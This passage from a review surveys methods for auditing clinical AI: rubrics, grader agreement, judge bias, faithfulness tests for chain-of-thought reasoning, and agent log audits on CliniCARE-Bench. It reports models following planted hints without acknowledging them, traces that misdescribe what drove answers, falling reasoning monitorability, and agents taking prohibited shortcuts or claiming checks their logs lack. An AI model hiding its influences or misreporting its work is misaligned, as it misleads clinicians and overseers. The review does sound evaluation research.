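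The uncertainty domain covers tone, which some grading ignores. "This is a migraine" and "this may be a migraine" can lead a doctor to act quite differently, and a good clinician chooses between the two wordings carefully.

Nobody has yet tested the rubric, and testing matters because two careful graders could easily give the headache trace different scores for completeness. A response scores 2 if it omits a critical component and this materially weakens its conclusion, and 3 if it covers everything critical but omits a supporting step. The trace left out the fact that the late scan could not rule out a bleed, but its recommended test was still right. Even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement when using the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, one of the instruments the rubric draws on.

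A dangerous response could also score well overall, because the suggested weighting for diagnostic tasks gives safety only 10% of the total. The rubric's separate flag for safety-critical errors guards against this.

### Turning reasoning into graphs

Another approach converts each trace into a diagram that a computer can compare with others. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), the points of the diagram are items such as findings and possible diagnoses, and the lines show, for example, that a finding supports or argues against a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 converted 750 traces that five models had written in March 2026 about 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The five models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 itself.

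Patel then measured how similar the graphs were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The measure combines the overlap in findings, diagnoses and descriptive terms with the similarity of the graphs' structure. Two models' graphs had an average similarity of 0.488 when both had diagnosed a case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong. Taken at face value, this means models reason no more alike when both are right than when both are wrong.

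The measure is too unreliable to support much of a conclusion, as Patel's own checks show:

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same trace, converted twice by GPT-5.4 | 0.825 |
| The same trace, converted by GPT-5.4 and by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.593 |
| Two models, both right | 0.488 |
| Two models, both wrong | 0.484 |
| Graphs with randomly shuffled labels | 0.466 |

The two main results are barely above the score for shuffled labels. In a related comparison of different cases, about 89% of the similarity came from the general shape of the graphs, which hardly varied, and only about 0.3% came from shared findings and diagnoses. A measure like that would probably give two models similar scores whether or not they reasoned alike.

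Using only the clinical content doesn't solve the problem. Two conversions of the same trace then have a similarity of just 0.43, partly because the converter can pick out or name the findings differently each time. Since two conversions of one trace can score this low, a low score for two different traces is weak evidence that the reasoning differs. Patel therefore presents the results as a failure to detect consistent reasoning rather than proof that there is none.

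The graphs may be more useful for examining a single trace. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the original text and judged 98.4% of the lines correct. An auditor could use a graph to find a diagnosis with no counterargument in the trace, though a second physician should repeat Patel's check first.

### How well graders agree

Raw agreement can make graders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two clinicians each mark 90% of steps correct, and they agree on 85% of steps. If they had marked at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

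κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor.

Several studies from 2026 report kappa for agreement in clinical grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians marked models' written answers as correct or not. *ASCENT* compares two model judges on whether a suggested diagnosis matched the reference. *Breaking Failure Cascades* compares a model judge with one medical student on individual reasoning steps. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compares an automated grader with three physicians who applied detailed criteria.

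| Graders | Source | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, 50 responses | Afrasyab | 0.47 |
| Two clinicians, 450 steps | Jiang and colleagues (Glasgow) | 0.56 |
| Physicians, written answers | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Each physician against two others, detailed criteria | *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | 0.81 |
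| Two small model judges, 1,411 steps | Jiang and colleagues (Glasgow) | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, 313 diagnoses | *ASCENT* | 0.62 |
| Model judge and medical student, 355 steps | *Breaking Failure Cascades* | 0.71 |
| Automated grader and majority of three physicians, detailed criteria | *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | 0.86 |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the two highest figures both come from the study with detailed criteria. Even in that study, physicians agreed much less about whether a model had applied evidence properly (kappas between 0.48 and 0.69), so judging an inference seems harder than checking a stated fact.

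The automated grader's 0.86 and the physicians' 0.81 were measured against different references, so the higher score doesn't mean the grader was better. The grader's marks were compared with the majority view of three physicians, while each physician's marks were compared with those of only two colleagues, plus a fourth physician who settled disputes.

Graders can also agree and all be wrong. Afrasyab found that four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 of 50 responses that this clinician had failed, and accepting any response that at least two of the four judges passed let through 16. Requiring all four to pass a response cut the number to 8 or 9, but so did using Grok alone, so adding judges did not remove the need to check them against clinicians.

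Model judges may also do worst on the steps that matter most. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when it checked ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but much less on concepts that researchers had deliberately altered (kappa 0.24). Smaller judges also score too generously. In MedThink-Bench, they gave Llama 3.3 70B's reasoning between 0.70 and 0.89, while larger judges gave it 0.52 to 0.55.

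Clinicians find false claims hard to grade too. Three geriatricians rated 300 reasoning traces for Zhu and colleagues, and their ratings agreed least with the automated score on invented medical claims. One geriatrician's ratings also differed noticeably from those of the other two, so an audit that uses a single clinician may partly measure that clinician's grading habits.

### Bias from the answer key and from tone

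A grader who knows the final diagnosis may fail a reasonable suggestion because it turned out to be wrong. The Glasgow audit shows how large this effect can be. When Kimi graded with the correct answer provided, the error rate for steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8% after training, the largest increase for any kind of step. When the team hid the answer and told Kimi not to penalise alternatives, this rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, an increase that could have been due to chance. The overall increase in errors was nearly the same under both grading methods.

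When the answer is hidden, a judge with less medical knowledge than the model under test may miss the model's mistakes. MedThink-Bench suggests a better solution, which is to give the judge the required reasoning steps. An auditor can also grade a sample with and without the answer and look for steps whose marks change.

In Glasgow, a confident style seems to have lowered marks. Grades from GLM-4-32B, one of the smaller judges, showed an increase in errors of 14.3 points with an ordinary prompt and 7.7 points with a prompt to ignore tone. Some confident wording was apparently counted as error under the ordinary prompt, though the second prompt also included worked examples, which may account for part of the difference. Other judges and human readers may well favour confident wording, so an auditor should test for bias in either direction by rewriting some steps in a different tone and grading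 them again.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Few auditors can afford to have clinicians grade every step, so a sensible compromise is for clinicians to grade a sample and a model judge to grade the rest. The sample then shows how often the judge is wrong. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong steps but also flags 10% of correct ones. If the true step-error rate is 5%, the judge will report:

(0.80 × 5%) + (0.10 × 95%) = 4% + 9.5% = **13.5%**

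The auditor can work backwards from this to the true rate:

(13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = **5%**

This correction can be no more accurate than the clinicians' marks, and it assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often outside the sample as in it. The difference between two systems' rates is usually more trustworthy than either rate alone, if the judge treats both writing styles alike.

When an audit allows very few errors, even a good judge isn't enough. The headache audit allows at most one dangerous reasoning error among 475 patients with a confirmed bleed, and a judge that misses 20% of errors could easily miss the one that decides the result. Clinicians should grade the traces for all 475 patients themselves, which would take about 160 hours at the pace assumed earlier.

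## Testing whether written reasoning affects the answer

Graders can check that every step in a trace is true and well argued and still not know whether those steps led to the answer. In the pulmonary embolism case, for example, the diagnosis may have come from the scan order.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasons that precede that answer in the text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how likely reasoning models were to give each possible answer as they wrote. The models typically made some passing guesses, then became confident of one answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning trace ended. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. The researchers could shorten traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

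There are four main ways to test whether the written reasoning matters.

| Test | What the auditor changes | Sign that the trace matters |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the facts | A finding in the patient's record | The trace takes up the new finding and the answer fits it |
| Corrupt the trace | Steps the model has already written | The answer changes |
| Remove the request for reasoning | The instruction to reason before answering | The answers get better or worse |
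| Insert a hint | A suggested answer, added to the question | The model follows the hint and the trace admits it |

Researchers developed the tests on general questions before anyone applied them to medicine. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two influential studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted clues in prompts, such as an answer that supposedly came from an expert, and found that models followed the clues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues truncated and paraphrased the written reasoning of Claude models and added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

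### Editing the patient's facts

In August 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues applied the first three tests to medicine in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They collected about 364,000 outputs from 14 models, mostly on four sets of medical questions. Eleven were open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the main result, the researchers made three kinds of edit they considered clinically meaningful. They swapped the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), or reversed a word for severity. The model then answered the edited question from scratch.

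One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that climbers get when they ascend too fast. Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. In its new trace, the model wrote that mountain sickness was also known as acute mountain sickness, discussed how to treat the acute disease, and chose acetazolamide again.

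The researchers sorted 10,615 such results from the 11 open-weight models by whether the trace mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentioned the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Trace did not mention the edit** | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The mountain sickness case belongs in the bottom left cell. Xu and colleagues call the share of cases in this cell the **chain-decoupling rate**. The rate was between 68% and 96% for nine of the 11 models. It was lower for Meditron-7B (26%) and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (51%) because their answers changed more often, but their traces mostly didn't mention the edits either.

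The team could not calculate the rate for the three closed models because it had saved only their final answers. The 72.9% figure therefore applies to small open-weight models and is not direct evidence about the products most doctors use.

### What the 72.9% includes

In many cases the unchanged answer was fine, so the figure should not be read as the share of cases in which the reasoning was fake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither clinician thought that a different option had clearly become correct. That 98.5% includes questions they found ambiguous, which made up 10% of one clinician's ratings and 38% of the other's. Acetazolamide is a treatment for chronic mountain sickness, so Llama's second answer was defensible even though its reasoning was about the wrong disease.

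If the answer shouldn't change, the result depends on whether the trace should have mentioned the edit, and often it didn't need to. The rates at which the researchers could apply each edit imply that about 60% of the edits changed only age or sex, which a doctor might reasonably leave out when explaining a choice of drug. Some of the edited questions may also have made little sense, since changing ages by rule can easily produce a 12-year-old with a 20-year smoking history. One clinician rated 55% of the edited questions fully valid, and the other rated only 37% fully valid.

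The researchers first searched the trace for the edited words. This would miss a paraphrase, so they repeated the analysis with a model judge that assessed whether the reasoning used the edit. The rate changed little, from 72.9% to 74.3%, so paraphrasing doesn't explain the result. However, no judge can detect a fact that the model considered but never wrote about. For example, the model might read that a patient has no fever, decide that this makes no difference, and leave it out of the trace.

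The name "decoupling" also doesn't fit the mountain sickness case, where the trace and the answer agree because both concern the acute disease. A model that overlooked the word "chronic", reasoned about the wrong disease and answered on that basis would be counted in the same cell. Its trace would faithfully record the misreading, and a doctor who read it could spot the mistake.

In the same audit, the researchers also added irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day. There is no good clinical reason for such a sentence to change an answer. Yet in eight of the nine open-weight models not specially trained to reason, these additions changed a larger share of answers than any of the three meaningful edits did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed 26% of its answers after an irrelevant sentence and 13% after a reversal of severity. The comparison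 is rough, because the researchers could add a sentence to any question but could reverse severity only where the question mentioned it.

### Choosing edits that should change the answer

Xu's edits, unlike the altered pairs in the headache audit, came with no effect on the answer agreed in advance. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a good example of an edit whose effect is clear. A man who weighs 50 kg needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The question gives the volume the drug spreads through (60 mL per kg) and the target concentration (0.5 units per mL):

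60 × 50 × 0.5 = **1,500 units**

If he weighs 100 kg, the dose doubles to 3,000 units, which is also one of the answer options. A model that still answers 1,500 is wrong, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. The medical model MedGemma 27B answered both versions correctly.

In that study, the models had to write the edits themselves. Only 228 of 900 attempts worked, according to automated judges. But a model may be bad at writing exam questions and still good at answering them, so in an audit, clinicians should write the edits.

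Deleting a fact is harder to interpret than changing one, because the remaining facts may be enough to support the same answer. In a March 2026 study, Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. They interpret this as a sign that most of the stated steps did not drive the answer.

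The researchers removed text from the question, though they describe this as removing reasoning steps. One case was a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that bacterial infections had put the baby in hospital several times, and the question still mentioned the hair and the blood cells. A good doctor would give the same diagnosis, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the infections played no part in the original one.

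The researchers also point out that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong (31% versus 5% for GPT-5). But GPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

An auditor also needs to know how often answers change when the input stays the same. Suppose deleting a finding from 100 headache records changes the advice in 15 of them. If rerunning the original records changes the advice in 9, the deletion accounts for only about 6 of the changes.

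### Corrupting or shortening the trace

Editing the trace tests its effect more directly. Xu and colleagues deleted steps, changed numbers, swapped neighbouring steps, inserted irrelevant remarks and cut off the second half, then had the model continue. In 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Accuracy can stay level while many answers change, though, because corrected answers offset new errors. Mistral-7B changed its answer after 22% of deletions, yet its average accuracy under all these edits was slightly higher than before. Some of those changes were probably due to instability, since inserting a neutral sentence changed 15% of its answers. The evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, which changed 15% of its answers after a deletion but only 3% after a neutral insertion, so at least some of the deleted steps seem to have affected its answers.

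If researchers remove part of the written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the result is also ambiguous. The removed part may have contributed to the original answer, but the model can still see the question and may work out the missing step again. When researchers cut a trace in half and let the model continue, it can rewrite everything they removed.

This weakens another of the audit's measures, the "early-commitment rate". A case counts towards it if the answer stays the same after at least one of three cuts to the trace, the mildest of which removes only the last quarter. Both reasoning-tuned models scored 93%, but in many of these cases the important steps may have come before the cut, or the model may have recreated them after it.

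Deleting single steps is an especially weak test of long traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which mostly uses mathematics problems, finds that steps with a large effect on the outcome are much more common when a model's thinking mode is off. With thinking mode on, traces ran from hundreds of steps to more than a thousand, so deleting one would rarely change the outcome.

### Harder questions and stronger errors

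Exam questions may need little written reasoning, especially if a model recognises the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether written reasoning affects the answer more on harder questions. They took non-clinical questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

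| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge exams | Difficult reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on the tasks they found harder. Question format doesn't explain this, because the same pattern appeared within the general knowledge exams. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a set of questions about global facts. The exact size of the difference is less certain, because the automatic method marked some correct answers to the puzzles as wrong. Two people labelled a random sample by hand and put the rates for the three columns at 0%, 15% and 24%.

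Jia and Mu's errors were also blunter than most of Xu's. They included confident claims that a wrong option was correct, whereas Xu's team might change a number or delete a step. Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, which changed only 3% of its answers when Xu's team changed a number and 6% when they deleted a step. The questions differed too, but the comparison suggests that Xu's near-zero effect came partly from using mild edits on fairly easy questions.

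Results from exam questions may therefore not apply to the difficult patients for whom a doctor most wants help. On hard cases, where the trace does affect the answer, one false statement in the trace can lead to wrong advice.

The evidence for this pattern is still limited. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the one trained to reason resisted most of the errors. A model that can't answer a question on its own might also follow any confident statement, including one it would never have written itself. In that case the test would partly measure how suggestible the model is.

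### Removing the request for reasoning

If a model is just as accurate without writing any reasoning, the reasoning may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues compared the accuracy of nine open-weight models with and without written reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 percentage points.

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, such as extracting information from records and classifying diseases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made 82 of the 95 models perform worse. The strongest models lost the least, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling by 1.6 points and GPT-4o by 3.5. Many of these tasks involve finding information in a record, so they may benefit less from reasoning than a difficult diagnosis would.

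These results are evidence that written reasoning often doesn't help, but they are poor evidence that it has no effect, and for some models they suggest that it does have one. Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1 points in Xu's comparison when it had to reason first, so something about writing the trace must have changed its answers, even if part of the loss came from the format. This counts against the view that the traces are decorative, though Xu and colleagues cite the test in support of it.

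Equal accuracy with and without written reasoning also wouldn't show whether the reasoning affects the answer when the model does write it. Someone who can add two numbers in their head may still rely on their written work when they add on paper.

### Inserting a hint

Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of their 100 questions identifying one option as correct. The hint was right in one version of the test and wrong in another. The models had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences before answering.

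| With a wrong hint | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (without any hint) | 26% (91%) | 20% (89%) | 13% (87%) |
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation acknowledged the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

When a hint suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5 and Gemini usually gave that answer and presented it as their own conclusion. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but was equally likely to follow it whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was correct, all three models chose the hinted option at least 99% of the time, and none acknowledged the hint.

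The sample is too small to rank the models by how often they follow hints. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 65% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 77% to 91% for Gemini. The acknowledgement rates come from a program that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements. The hint was also crude, because a user who announces the correct answer may seem to be giving an instruction. An auditor could use a more realistic hint, such as a note in the record saying that the referring doctor suspects migraine.

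A short explanation may also leave out hints that the full trace mentions. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Afolabi's team could see only the explanations that GPT-5 and Gemini gave in their answers, so the hints may have been mentioned in the hidden reasoning, which a doctor using these products wouldn't see either.

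The open-weight models Young tested mostly acknowledged influential hints more often than leading models did in earlier work. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Part of any difference may come from how acknowledgment was measured, since three ways of classifying Young's cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

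Newer models are also no longer misled by some of the old hints. Afolabi and colleagues retested one by showing the models three sample questions whose correct answer was always B. When B was wrong on the real question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Passing one hint test therefore does not reliably predict how a model will handle a different hint.

### The dispute over unmentioned hints

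Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model doesn't mention a hint in its written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A language model's calculation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so every trace leaves something out.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. But replacing some of those traces with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. This means the traces had affected the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

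A hint can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what the model writes in its trace. For example, it may lead the model to dwell on the one finding that supports the hinted diagnosis. The trace then accurately shows that this finding contributed to the answer, but not that the hint made the model focus on it. Zaman and Srivastava found statistical evidence of such indirect effects.

They also asked each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention it rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option, extra attempts made little difference. These results suggest that some omissions happen by chance, while others persist even when the question is repeated many times.

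Their argument is a good reason not to call every such trace false. It is less reassuring to a doctor, who normally reads one explanation rather than 16. If a model recommends discharge because an earlier note said "migraine", and the explanation leaves out that note, the doctor will think two independent opinions agree, which is dangerous whether one calls the omission unfaithful or merely incomplete.

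### Decorative reasoning and misleading reasoning

Xu and colleagues call a reasoning trace "decorative" if it does not drive the final answer. They point out that this is a weaker claim than calling it "unfaithful", which also requires the trace to misdescribe what did drive the answer.

Doctors also give explanations that played no part in reaching the diagnosis. A dermatologist may recognise shingles at a glance and only then write that the patient has a blistering rash in a band on one side of the chest. The dermatologist made the diagnosis from the rash before writing the note, but the note describes the rash correctly, so a colleague can use it to check the diagnosis. A model's trace could be useful in the same way even if the model had settled on the answer before writing it.

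Corrupting or removing a model's written reasoning can at most show that the model doesn't need it to reach its answer. Hint tests come closer to showing that an explanation is misleading, because the auditor knows what changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. None of these tests replaces grading the reasoning steps for factual errors.

A hospital that uses a second program to read the trace and approve or block advice needs stronger evidence that the trace drives the answer than a doctor who uses the trace as a list of points to check. If the trace doesn't drive the answer, the second program may approve advice because the written reasoning is sound, even though that reasoning didn't produce the advice.

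### Evidence on newer models

No published study seems to have run all four tests on the leading models of late 2026 with clinical cases. The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on decisions such as whether to halt the deployment of a system. Changing how a report framed its findings reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions. The models' explanations acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of cases. They acknowledged changes to numbers, which are easier to name, more often.

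Developers' own assessments differ from model to model. Anthropic says the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor that model through its reasoning (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Neither assessment is about clinical work, but OpenAI's is a reason not to assume this problem will disappear as models improve.

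Two of the tests work even though both companies hide the raw reasoning. An outside auditor can change a finding in the patient's record, or add a colleague's mistaken diagnosis, and compare the advice and the explanation that the doctor would see.

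## Checking an AI agent's investigation from its logs

An agent's action log is better evidence of what it did than its written reasoning, because the log comes from the software that fetches the records, not from the model. If the agent reports that it reviewed all the blood results but the complete log contains no request for them, that claim is false.

The log doesn't show how the agent used what it found, so the auditor may also need to remove a result from the record and run the case again. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Decision2Care that makes this quick. It picks from lists of options instead of writing text, records a probability for each option at every step, and finishes a case in about two seconds. Removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered its accuracy on patients with pancreatitis by 54 percentage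 points, while removing the scan reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. An auditor can run the same experiment on an ordinary language-model agent, although the ones in that study took more than 90 seconds per case.

### The procedure

1. **List the required and prohibited actions.** For each clinical question, clinicians write down what a defensible investigation must include and which shortcuts would invalidate it. They also define what evidence each possible answer needs.
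2. **Replay the log.** The auditor goes through the agent's requests in order and compares them with the lists. If the report describes a check that the log doesn't contain, the auditor grades what the agent did, not what it wrote.
3. **Check each cited fact.** A program can confirm that the agent retrieved the record it cites. A clinician or a model judge then decides whether that record supports the claim, for the right patient and at the right time.
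4. **Decide whether the evidence allowed a verdict.** Sometimes the right answer is that the record doesn't settle the question. An empty search can help to establish this, provided the agent searched in the right place.

An audit of an agent that places orders or writes in the record also needs to check that those actions took effect. Tang and Wang (2026) warn in *MedHarnessBench*, a set of 342 healthcare tasks for agents, that a plausible response may rest on an order that never went through.

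### A kidney question worked through

CliniCARE-Bench, the set of 750 patient cases mentioned earlier, includes a question about whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Injured kidneys clear less creatinine, a waste product, so its level in the blood rises. The threshold is a rise of 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's usual level, or 1.5 times that level, whichever comes first. An agent has four possible verdicts:

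| Verdict | When the record supports it |
|---|---|
| **Yes** | At least one creatinine value in the 48 hours reaches the threshold |
| **No** | At least two values fall within the 48 hours and none reaches the threshold |
| **Indeterminate: lack of data** | The record has no usual level, too few later values, or no reliable time for the scan |
| **Indeterminate: medically ambiguous** | The patient is on long-term dialysis, so creatinine doesn't reflect the kidneys, or the usual level varied too much |

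Suppose a patient's usual creatinine level is 0.9, which puts the threshold at 1.2. A doctor orders the scan at 8 a.m. on Monday, and the patient has it at 3 p.m. Creatinine is 1.0 at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, 1.1 at 6 a.m. on Wednesday and 1.3 at noon on Wednesday.

The 48 hours end at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, so the noon value of 1.3 counts and the answer is yes. An agent that counted the 48 hours from when the doctor ordered the scan would stop at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, miss that value and answer no.

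Another agent answers yes because the billing codes for the hospital stay include acute kidney injury. The answer is correct, but a code for the whole stay doesn't show when the injury happened. The log shows that the agent never opened the creatinine results. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer for a patient whose kidney injury happened a week before the scan. CliniCARE-Bench's lists of prohibited actions include relying on an administrative code alone and treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure.

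### Results for 16 agents

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, published CliniCARE-Bench in August 2026. It has 25 questions, each asked about 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of real, anonymised records from one Boston hospital. For each question, clinicians listed four to nine required actions and three to eight prohibited ones. The agents could search one patient's record, run calculations and read a library of guidelines. GPT-5.5 then graded each agent's report and log against the lists.

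A verdict counts as accurate only if it matches the reference exactly, so choosing the wrong kind of "indeterminate" is an error. Defect-free accuracy also requires that the agent took no prohibited action. The table gives the results for seven of the 16 systems, including the most and least accurate.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Firm verdict on an unsettled case | Abstention on a settled case |
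|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

The gap between the two measures was smallest for GPT-5.5, at 4.8 percentage points, and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 14.8. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it works out as follows:

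- **Correct verdicts:** 72.7% of 750 = 545
- **Correct verdicts with no prohibited action:** 57.9% of 750 = 434
- **Correct verdicts that broke a rule:** 545 − 434 = 111
- **Share of correct verdicts that broke a rule:** 111 ÷ 545 = **20%**, or about one in five

For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives about one in 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from seventh on accuracy to twelfth on defect-free accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Luna rose from twelfth to seventh. The top two systems stayed in the same order. The extra measure would therefore have been of little use to a buyer choosing between the top two, but very useful to one comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna.

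The systems invented few sources. At least 98.5% of the record identifiers in each system's reports matched something the agent had retrieved, and the cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of the claims. But the reports covered only 60% to 84% of the findings that the questions required, and cited only 41% to 70% of the guidelines that applied. An auditor who checked only the citations would have missed most of these omissions, because a report can cite everything correctly and still leave out the most important result.

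### Firm verdicts on unsettled cases

All 16 systems gave firm verdicts too readily. They answered yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the reference verdict was "indeterminate", whereas they abstained in 7.3% to 16.5% of cases where the record settled the question.

The two rates have different denominators. The published figures imply 150 unsettled cases and 600 settled ones, so Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 32 unwarranted verdicts and 67 unwarranted abstentions. The abstentions create more work for staff, who have to review cases the agent could have closed. The unwarranted verdicts are probably more dangerous because nobody has a reason to review them. Chatrath and colleagues chose the mix of cases deliberately, so a hospital would have to measure its own mix.

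Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unwarranted verdicts but the highest rate of prohibited shortcuts among its correct verdicts. An audit should report both rates, because an agent that is cautious about when to answer can still be careless about how it reaches the answer.

Rerunning a case is a poor way to find these errors. In a smaller test, five systems each tried 148 cases three times and gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy by only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

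### The patient whose fluid nobody tested

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) came into hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by toxins that build up in the blood when the liver fails. An episode usually has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating the trigger. The agents had to decide whether there was enough evidence in the patient's record to establish a trigger.

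In a blog post for Scale AI, Chatrath and colleagues report that the agents found the patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and had abnormal blood salts and injured kidneys. Any of these could have set off the confusion. But the patient also had ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. This fluid can become infected, which is the most dangerous of the possible triggers, and the only way to find out is to draw some off with a needle and test it. Nobody did this before the patient's stay ended, so nobody can now confirm or exclude the infection, and the reference verdict is "indeterminate: lack of data".

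Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a firm verdict, twelve yes and one no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of the thirteen ruled out an infection of the fluid based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, although the rules prohibited ruling it out without testing the fluid itself. One Claude agent, all three Gemini agents and three open-weight agents made this mistake. None of the five OpenAI agents did, but all five still gave a firm verdict.

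GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent to point out that a key trigger had gone unchecked. It then answered "no" with 88% confidence. The three agents that gave the reference verdict, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, took none of the actions the question required. GLM-5.2 was 95% confident in that verdict, and DeepSeek was 0% confident.

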